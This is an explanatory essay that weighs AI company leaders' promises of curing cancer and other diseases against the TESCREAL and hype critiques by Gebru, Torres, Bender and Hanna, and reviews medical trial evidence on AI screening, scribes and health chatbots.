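# The argument that promised AI cures are marketing and ideology: Gebru, Torres, Bender and Hanna

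## What cures have AI companies promised, and who are the critics?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, have each said publicly that AI may cure cancer or end disease altogether. Two of them have put this about a decade away. Critics explain such statements in two main ways. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the wider promise of an AI-made utopia to a family of ideologies, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat it as sales talk.

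Most of the promises concern future systems rather than the software on sale now. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most or all intellectual tasks. AGI has no agreed definition, so a promise for "ten years after AGI" has no date until someone says what would count as AGI.

The speakers usually phrase their statements as predictions, hedged with "maybe" or "I think." The word "promise" still seems fair, if only because one of the speakers has used it himself.

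### The promises of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what the world might look like if AI goes well. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or could take much longer. His medical forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

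Amodei bases the forecast on his estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks a large supply of extra talent could make such discoveries come ten times faster, and gives three reasons: the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, the successful projects were often scrappy and not heavily funded, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes generally. At ten times the pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

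Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, and he spends much of the essay on what intelligence cannot speed up. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and biological data is often too poor to settle a question. A project such as curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time regardless of intelligence, so he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year. Clinical trials worry him less. He argues that they are slow mostly because the average new drug barely works, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit, and that a drug with a large effect could get through in about a year. This argument depends on the assumption that AI will find drugs far better than the usual ones.

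Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases are possible, with some rare cancers left over. The current trend would not be enough, since a fall of 2% a year for a hundred years would still leave about 13% of the original death rate. The rest would have to come from treatments that he hopes AI will make practical, such as drugs that stop tumours early and regimens fitted to each cancer's genome. His list also includes Alzheimer's disease, genetic disease, most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. He warns that the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

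Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, made his version of the promise on American television in April 2025. He had a stronger scientific record than the other two, having shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told CBS News that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He was speaking of design, the stage before anyone tests the drug on patients. VentureBeat reported that he went on to say "one day maybe we can cure all disease". Asked about the end of disease, he answered that it was "within reach", and Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog, quotes him as adding "Maybe within the next decade or so". Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), repeated the ten-year timeline but left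 out most of his hedging.

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff that is supposed to fulfill this promise by using AlphaFold to look for drugs. He believes that moving the search from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it a thousand times more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical work, which comes before any test on people, and that it hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year.

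Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was much vaguer. In a blog post called "Abundant Intelligence", published on 23 September 2025, he suggested that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could work out a cure for cancer, or perhaps provide a tutor for every student on earth. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes his conclusion that with too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. The Decoder connected the post with a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia.

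Altman commits himself to very little. He says "maybe", gives no date, and does not explain in the passage how computing power would lead to a treatment. Yet of the three men's statements up to that point, his is the most plainly tied to a request for resources, because he presents the cure as a reason to build data centres. Despite his hedging, The Independent reported the statement as a claim that AI could be close to curing cancer.

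### Amodei's post of August 2026

On 15 August 2026, Amodei responded on X to people who blamed the public's dislike of AI on his warnings about its dangers. He attributed the dislike to a decades-old crisis of trust in companies and governments, which he said cheerful advertising would not fix. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Amodei wrote that the promise of a cancer cure was by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. He wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world."

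Unusually for a chief executive, Amodei conceded that the cures had not arrived and that talking about them no longer persuaded anyone, but he did not withdraw the forecast. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei saw "early glimmers" of remarkable results in Anthropic's biological work and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments to point to.

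Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that the company's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion, which depended almost entirely on what the technology would do later. She also reported a reply from an OpenAI employee, who doubted that results would be enough to win trust because drug companies deliver medical advances all the time, yet people trust them less than almost any other industry. The employee added that the public would look at prices, access, lobbying and who ended up with the power. Within days, Altman also mocked the offer of cures in exchange for control as a "terrible sales pitch", according to The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

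On 23 September, less than six weeks after the post, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that Amodei was predicting cures again, saying that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. He could now point to Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that might turn out to be a new gene-editing mechanism.

### The founders' letter and the share-sale video

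On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the disclosure document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. It included a letter from the company's seven co-founders. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage on medicine. The founders believe that AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". They name cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They qualify the whole list with "potentially", give no deadline and leave out mental illness. They also hedge about the molecular machine, which "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

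Two weeks later the caution had gone. Anthropic began marketing the shares on 10 November with a video about 42 minutes long. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes Amodei in it on cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, which he said would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." If people do this right, he added, they can create "an age of miracles". (Doctors, and a former German health minister, quickly called the timetable impossible.)

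The video's deadline is close to the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. He wrote then that, if AI advanced quickly, his whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years, or between late 2031 and late 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 falls at the far end of that range. But the video drops the essay's qualifications. It counts from the present, while the essay counted from the arrival of powerful AI. In the essay, Amodei expected only "improved treatment" for heart disease, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and wrote that most mental illness could "probably" be cured, while noting that he was no expert in psychiatric disease. In the video, all four become relics. Some of this is the difference between writing an essay and talking to a camera. But he gave the least qualified version of the forecast to the people he was asking for money, three months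 after he had called such talk a cliché.

TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes in full a sentence from the video about who should be allowed to build all this. Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" will also be the one with "the license to operate that society trusts", and that society will believe it can build the benefits in the right way. In business, a licence to operate usually means the public's consent to a company's activities rather than a legal permit. Amodei was arguing that care about risk earns this consent, and the cures are a large part of what the public would get in return.

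According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, generally chooses the majority of the board.

Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised $26 billion more, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Singh (2026) recounts in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that before the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei talked about his father and a treatment that came too late for him. An investor could take that as salesmanship, but it could equally be the reason he cares about the subject. He had made the same forecast at length two years before the listing, so it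 is hard to believe that he invented it for the occasion.

TechSpot reports that about a week before the video came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant strides in treating disease within 12 to 18 months and said that AI could eventually make death a choice.

### The critics and their four claims

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. Émile Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist, someone who believed that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres now uses that inside knowledge to argue against the movement. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the disputed paper with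 Gebru. Alex Hanna is a sociologist who also worked at Google and is now at DAIR. Because the four are colleagues and allies, their agreement should count for less than agreement between strangers.

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in April 2024 in *First Monday*, a peer-reviewed online journal. The paper is about the ideas behind the race to build AGI. The acronym in its title stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to enhance humans radically, including by ending ageing) to longtermism. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) is a book for general readers about AI hype, by which they mean overselling automated systems in ways that serve those who sell or fund them. It includes practical advice on recognising and resisting such hype.

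Applied to cures, the two works yield four claims:

1. The promises are marketing.
2. They express an ideology, which the speakers may hold quite sincerely.
3. They distract from present harms, meaning damage that AI systems and their makers do now, for example to patients, workers or people wrongly judged by software.
4. They legitimise corporate power, by making a few companies look like the necessary route to a great public good.

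These claims can be true or false separately. Evidence that Amodei is sincere counts only against the crudest form of the marketing claim, that the promise is a lie told for money, because people can believe their own sales pitches. The forecast could also come true and still have helped sell shares. The distraction claim is about the audience, so establishing it would require showing that people who hear about cures pay less attention to the harms.

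Amodei anticipated most of these criticisms in the opening pages of his essay, where he explains why he had previously said so little about the benefits of AI. He writes that companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists, or as if they were trying to distract from the downsides. He adds that he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation, and that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. The critics and Amodei, their most prominent target, therefore agree on what a bad promise would look like, but disagree about whether he has made one.

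The critics were not responding to his video, and both pairs write mostly about utopian promises in general rather than medicine. Where they do not mention cures, applying their argument to cures is an inference, and it may hold better for "death a choice" than for a drug against one kind of tumour.

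## How does the TESCREAL argument explain these promises?

Gebru and Torres try to explain why anyone wants to build AGI. They argue that the seven TESCREAL movements, which have roots in eugenics, look forward to a technological paradise. In their account, members see AGI as the most direct way to get there, so the richest of them have paid for a race to build it. Gebru and Torres mention cures only as part of that paradise.

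Torres went through the seven in 2023, in a public conversation with Gebru published as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In plainer words, they are:

- Transhumanism: people should enhance themselves with technology, perhaps until they are no longer human.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which took shape around 1990.
- Singularitarianism: AI will begin to improve itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
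- Cosmism: our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people should train themselves to reason as well as possible.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermism: the far future matters so much because most of the people who could ever live would live then.

The first four are fairly similar visions of the future. Rationalism and effective altruism are closer to methods, and someone could use either without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru made this point in the conversation, though she thinks the habit of maximising some quantity is common to all seven.

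### Shared people, shared money

The acronym began as a shorter way to name a whole cluster of ideologies. Torres told the Truthdig audience that lists of one person's affiliations kept interrupting the draft. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had taken part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

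Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, also traces how these ideologies overlap with the early funding of all three companies whose heads now promise cures. Hassabis secured an investment in DeepMind from the billionaire Peter Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a singularitarian conference. Thiel, Elon Musk, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later committed an enormous fraud.

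This is good evidence that the movements helped start the race, but weaker evidence about what any particular person in it believes. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) notes that Gebru and Torres say the ideologies drive the race but acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds them.

Ozy Brennan doubts that Torres sticks to the distinction. Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, with the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky expects that AGI built with our current understanding would wipe out humanity, and he wants research to pause indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is to blame for the deaths of sick children. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that would puzzle an outsider, for example that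 human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. The label is useful for pointing out these shared assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

Andreessen promises cures as part of his argument for speed, citing sick children as a reason to hurry, while Yudkowsky would halt the work anyway. Both belong to the TESCREAL bundle, so membership in it is a poor predictor of who will make such promises.

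Torres has replied to this sort of objection in two ways. The first reply is that the camps disagree about means. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". The camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In the second reply, given to Sirius (2023) in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres agreed that transhumanists vary a lot in their politics, and said the term is meant to point to the worst aspects of these movements, which have also become the most influential. That seems reasonable, but it makes the label harder to use, because a critic then has to show that Amodei or Hassabis belongs to the worst strand, and a list of early investors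 can't show that.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give a similar warning in *Unsocial Intelligence*, though they have more sympathy for the critics. They want democratic participation in deciding what sort of AI is worth building, but they name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Their warning concerns ideas of AGI, which vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. One other proposal is based on whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, and another on whether it could make coffee in an ordinary American home. None of these definitions requires human immortality. Gebru and Torres also stress that AGI has no settled definition, but they use this point in their argument about testing.

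### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who reproduces. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, according to Globaia, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. It worked across generations, so even its supporters could expect only slow results.

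The second wave replaced selective breeding with technology. Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s and raised the possibility of altering people within a single generation, and by the 1980s enthusiasts were also discussing nanotechnology. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who named the movement in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. According to Torres, transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human when they might be able to create something better than a human.

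The link between TESCREAL and AGI is Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and said his aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a roundabout connection between AGI and eugenics and was surprised by how direct it was.

An obvious objection is that this argument faults ideas for their origins. *Robots are Racist*, a Pirate Wires polemic against Gebru, crudely paraphrases her argument as a claim that people who want to build AGI are "basically Nazis". She doesn't say that, but the objection is still serious. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to establish the randomised experiment. Clinical trials depend on both men's work, and hardly anyone thinks this discredits them. An idea's origins can suggest which problems to check for, but they don't show that the idea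 has those problems.

According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres find the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave "pervasive" among TESCREAL communities today, and point to support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ, and to a general preoccupation with intelligence scores. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal metric that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. This evidence is more relevant than Huxley's presidency because it concerns living people, but it is still mostly a collection of bad examples, which isn't enough to establish how common the attitudes are.

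Other writers have taken the lineage argument further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the lineage to argue that the AI safety movement leaves Black and marginalised people out of the humanity it hopes to save. Quinn's *Disabling Intelligences* (2026) discusses a book of the same name that links AI to the legacy of eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. On the evidence above, I think that goes too far, because a research programme can be right about a technical problem even if it has ties to objectionable ideas.

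### Paradise, doom and profit

In the November 2025 interview *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres said that believers tend to see everything as an engineering problem. In their view, a superintelligence would be a super-engineer that could build paradise. The same machine could also destroy everyone if its makers got it wrong, and Gebru and Torres call these two prospects "two sides of the same coin". Bostrom wrote that doom was the default outcome of a badly aligned AGI, but still wanted someone to build an aligned one.

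Torres told Sirius that ideology does not drive AI in general. Torres attributes the race to AGI to both profit and ideology, because Microsoft and Google expect to make billions and the people who set the goal believed in it. DeepMind is the strongest evidence that belief mattered. AGI was a fringe pursuit with no obvious route to a profit in 2010, when Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded the company to pursue it. Legg had spoken at the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis, according to Torres, attended many transhumanist conferences.

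Ideology may well explain why these companies set out to build artificial general intelligence, but profit explains much more of what has happened since. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 only needed to believe that the shares would go up. By now, the companies could probably keep racing to build it without the ideology.

### Curing ageing and curing cancer

The closest thing in the paper to a promise of cures is a quotation from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2006 that "Illness, as we know it, will be eradicated." Globaia places it in the paper's discussion of utopia. Kurzweil's previous sentence is about transcending "our frail bodies", so he meant more than better medicine.

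Torres's usual example is ageing. In the 2023 Truthdig conversation, Torres said longtermists hope that an aligned AGI, when told to "cure aging", would think for about a minute and then do it. Torres was explaining why believers might see present harms as minor by comparison. In the 2025 interview, which ZNetwork reprinted in full, Torres again said that believers expect superintelligence to find a way to "cure" ageing, so that people can live forever or upload their minds to computers.

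Ending ageing is a different aim from treating disease. A cancer treatment is meant to give a patient back the years the tumour would have taken. Ending ageing would lengthen even a healthy person's life, which is a central transhumanist goal. The line is blurry because cancer and Alzheimer's disease become more common with age, but most of the promises fall fairly clearly on one side. Brockman's remark about making death a choice and Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan both fit the TESCREAL account well. The promise of a cancer cure doesn't need that explanation, since people who have never heard of transhumanism want one and his father's death gives Amodei a personal reason to want one too.

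Torres makes a similar distinction. When Sirius asked about altering embryos' genes to prevent horrific diseases, Torres said it could be permissible in some circumstances, but worried that it would lead to enhancement, and to someone deciding which traits count as better. Torres also sympathised with disabled scholars who do not want a world without people like them. The eugenics argument therefore applies more to genetic disease, which is on Amodei's list, than to tumours.

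The TESCREAL account might explain why AI cures are promised alongside much longer lives, all from the same technology. Amodei's essay lists curing cancer with doubling the human lifespan, and expects one kind of machine to do both. Someone who only wanted to cure cancer could fund cancer research, or software built for it. But there are also less exotic explanations for combining these promises. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a belief that technology is superior to every other way of solving problems. A person could hold that belief about cancer without any interest in posthumans.

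### The arithmetic of future people

Longtermism is where the argument gets its numbers. Torres cites an estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, and sets it against the 1.3 billion who live in multidimensional poverty today, which means that they lack several basic things at once. Suppose that some project raises the chance of that vast future by 10⁻⁴⁰, far too little for anyone to detect. Its expected value is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability:

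10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

10¹⁸ ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 770 million

So the project is worth 10¹⁸ expected lives, about 770 million times the number of people in poverty. Torres is using a style of reasoning that Bostrom has used himself. Sirius reproduces a passage in which Bostrom assumes a smaller future population and concludes that a minuscule cut in extinction risk is worth more than billions of human lives.

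In this calculation, a treatment that saved a billion people would be worth a billionth as much as the undetectable improvement above. Anyone who reasoned this way should be willing to put off curing cancer for decades if the delay made the long-term future even slightly safer. The arithmetic can explain why a longtermist would care so much about AGI going well, but it gives them very little reason to promise cures, except to win support.

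Longtermists do rely on the huge numbers. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. But Brennan writes that thinkers in these movements generally see arguments that let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff override everything else, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", as undesirable paradoxes. Many, including Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, are looking for a counterargument, though that is a weaker position than having one. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon and think the danger is considerable, so they don't need to rely on probabilities like 10⁻⁴⁰.

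### The case for well-scoped systems

The paper's engineering argument does not depend on what anyone believes about the future. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do. A machine that could do any task under any circumstances has no specific job, so nobody can draw up tests to show where it is safe to use. Gebru and Torres think this already applies to systems that companies sell as steps towards AGI.

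One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. According to Globaia, Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Detecting a particular crop disease or translating a particular language would qualify. AlphaFold is a good example in medicine, although it comes from one of the companies they criticise. Biologists can compare the protein shapes it predicts with those measured in the laboratory. This well-scoped system is Hassabis's strongest scientific credential, but he names no testable task when he talks of ending all disease.

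The argument is weaker against drugs than against chatbots. A clinical trial tests a drug the same way whether a chemist, AlphaFold or a general-purpose model proposed the molecule. Biologists can likewise check in the laboratory whether the molecular machine that Claude found edits genes. A chatbot's medical advice goes straight to the patient without any such test. But a successful trial would show only that the drug works, not whether the general-purpose system behind it gives safe answers to the questions it still takes on every other subject.

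## Why do Bender and Hanna call promised cures hype, and what does the medical evidence show?

Unlike Gebru and Torres, Bender and Hanna are mostly uninterested in what the people building AGI believe. In *The AI Con*, they grant that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but think it matters more that the marketing works.

Bender and Hanna argue, roughly, that when a company makes a huge claim, investors who are afraid of missing out supply the money. In the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all venture capital, $27.1 billion, went to AI and machine learning companies. In their account, employers, hospitals and governments hear the same claims, buy the software and rely on it for things it can't do, which often hurts people other than the buyers. In 2017, for instance, the Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good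 morning" into "attack them".

In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna list promises the public hears about AI. One is that "AI is on the verge of doing science for us", including "medical breakthroughs (discovering a cure for cancer!)". They call the promises on this list "by and large, AI hype". But the examples that follow are of software already in use, such as exam grading and self-driving cars, and none is an attempt to find a drug.

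A cancer cure doesn't fit the pattern very well, because no hospital can buy one yet. If the promise fails, shareholders will lose money first. Bender and Hanna's argument about the term "AI" fits better. They call it a marketing term for a jumble of different technologies, and think that lumping these together makes each one seem more capable than it is. A hospital manager who has heard that AI is about to cure cancer may be more willing to buy a chatbot.

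Like Gebru and Torres, Bender and Hanna approve of AI systems that are "well scoped, well tested" and trained on suitable data. One of their examples is image processing that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

In their book, Bender and Hanna also describe a medical product they consider harmful, an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it to determine how long it would pay for patients to stay in nursing homes. The estates of two dead patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had cut off care too early, knew that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, and counted on very few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm was wrong about patients who didn't appeal.

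If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth behaved appallingly, but it is hard to blame hype for that. An insurer that knew about the software's errors and kept using it to pay for less nursing care was not misled by marketing.

### The dispute with Robert Wachter

In *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* (2026), an episode of their podcast recorded on 2 February, Bender and Hanna read out and attacked an essay by Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The New York Times had published the essay two weeks earlier.

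Wachter now asks ChatGPT or OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, many of the questions he used to ask colleagues in passing. He finds the answers nearly always useful but occasionally wrong, so he checks them before acting. He argues that American medicine costs too much and fails too many people, so AI doesn't have to be perfect and "just has to be better" than the care patients get now. He would start by using AI for paperwork, and he wants regulators to vet any AI that acts without a clinician.

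Hanna's main objection is that a chatbot isn't accountable for terrible advice the way a colleague is. Bender adds that people tend to defer to a machine's output, which is called automation bias. Even a doctor who reviews an answer carefully may miss what it left out.

They also dislike AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes. Wachter says his hospital uses them with the patient's permission. Bender had spoken to a doctor elsewhere who thought patients couldn't give meaningful permission, because nobody made clear where the recording went, how long the company kept it or whether it would be used to train other systems. That doctor had also heard from interpreters that doctors were starting to dictate to the software during visits, which left the interpreters unsure whom the doctors were addressing.

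Hanna said that many nurses see the recordings as a way for employers to watch them. They also consider writing up a patient's chart part of the care, because it is how they spot sudden changes. Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have also demonstrated against unregulated algorithmic tools.

Their last complaint is that, as Hanna said, the benchmarks for health chatbots typically come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI, for example, built HealthBench with 262 physicians and advertises this as close collaboration. Bender and Hanna think the doctors were mostly doing piecework, labelling the chatbot's answers, though Hanna was partly guessing because she couldn't find out how OpenAI had recruited them. Bender added that a company can change its product after somebody has tested it.

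Good trial results could answer some of these objections but not all. Hanna said medical AI acting without supervision shouldn't exist, however accurate it is. Wachter would presumably allow it if the evidence were strong enough, so their disagreement on that point isn't only about the facts.

They also disagree about what to compare AI with. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog review, complains that the book lists the harms of AI in health care and ignores the benefits. Bender answered Wachter by asking why the alternative has to be so bad. She would remove for-profit insurers and private equity from health care, and give staff more time with patients. That might well be better than a chatbot, but it isn't an option for a doctor who has a full waiting room now.

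### What the trials found

The best evidence for Wachter's view comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored the scans for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms.

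Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused trouble. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. They published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did.

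Bender and Hanna could welcome this result too, since it concerns the kind of tool they approve of. The trial also shows how slow testing is. It began in 2021 with existing software, and the final results took almost five years.

The benefits of AI scribes look smaller. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two products or to neither. Over two months, one product cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors said the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors. None of this evidence affects the objections about consent or the surveillance of nurses.

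*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their records as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study, so Hanna's complaint about vendors applies, but the study took place in working clinics and the errors were of a kind that harms patients.

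Automation bias is also a real problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the rest, though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The experiment shows that doctors can miss a chatbot's errors, but not how often they do in practice, because Wachter describes errors as rare and the researchers put them in half of these doctors' cases.

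Patients using chatbots on their own are in a worse position than doctors. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which it says is not for diagnosis or treatment, and Bender thinks this wording keeps the product just outside medical regulation. The following month, Bean and colleagues published a randomised study in Nature Medicine in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through invented medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35%, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on benchmarks that test chatbots alone.

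### Doubts about AI doing science

Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, and some of their scepticism is now out of date. The blog review quotes the book's argument that systems trained on past data leave scientists with possibilities that are "narrow indeed". That no longer holds, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

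Other doubts have held up better. In *Science Is a Human Endeavor* (2024), Bender and Hanna answered "Not likely" to the question of whether AI would someday do all our scientific research. The proofs don't settle that, because science involves much more than proving theorems. Bender and Hanna also worry in their book that the prestige of AI will draw scientists towards questions that suit the tools. If anything, the success in mathematics makes this more plausible, since mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whereas testing whether a drug shrinks tumours requires giving it to patients and waiting.

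Burns (2025), in *The Silicon Illusion*, takes the scepticism too far. He objects that laboratories could never verify more than a tiny fraction of the 200 million protein shapes AlphaFold has predicted. He also cites a study in which its predictions for one family of proteins, the serpins, didn't match the measured shapes. But nobody checks a method by repeating every use of it. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold did extremely well at predicting structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Biologists have good reason to trust it in general and to look out for exceptions like the serpins.

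The steps that follow a prediction are harder than the prediction itself. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech and relies on self-reports, but an AI company has little reason to invent a growing backlog.

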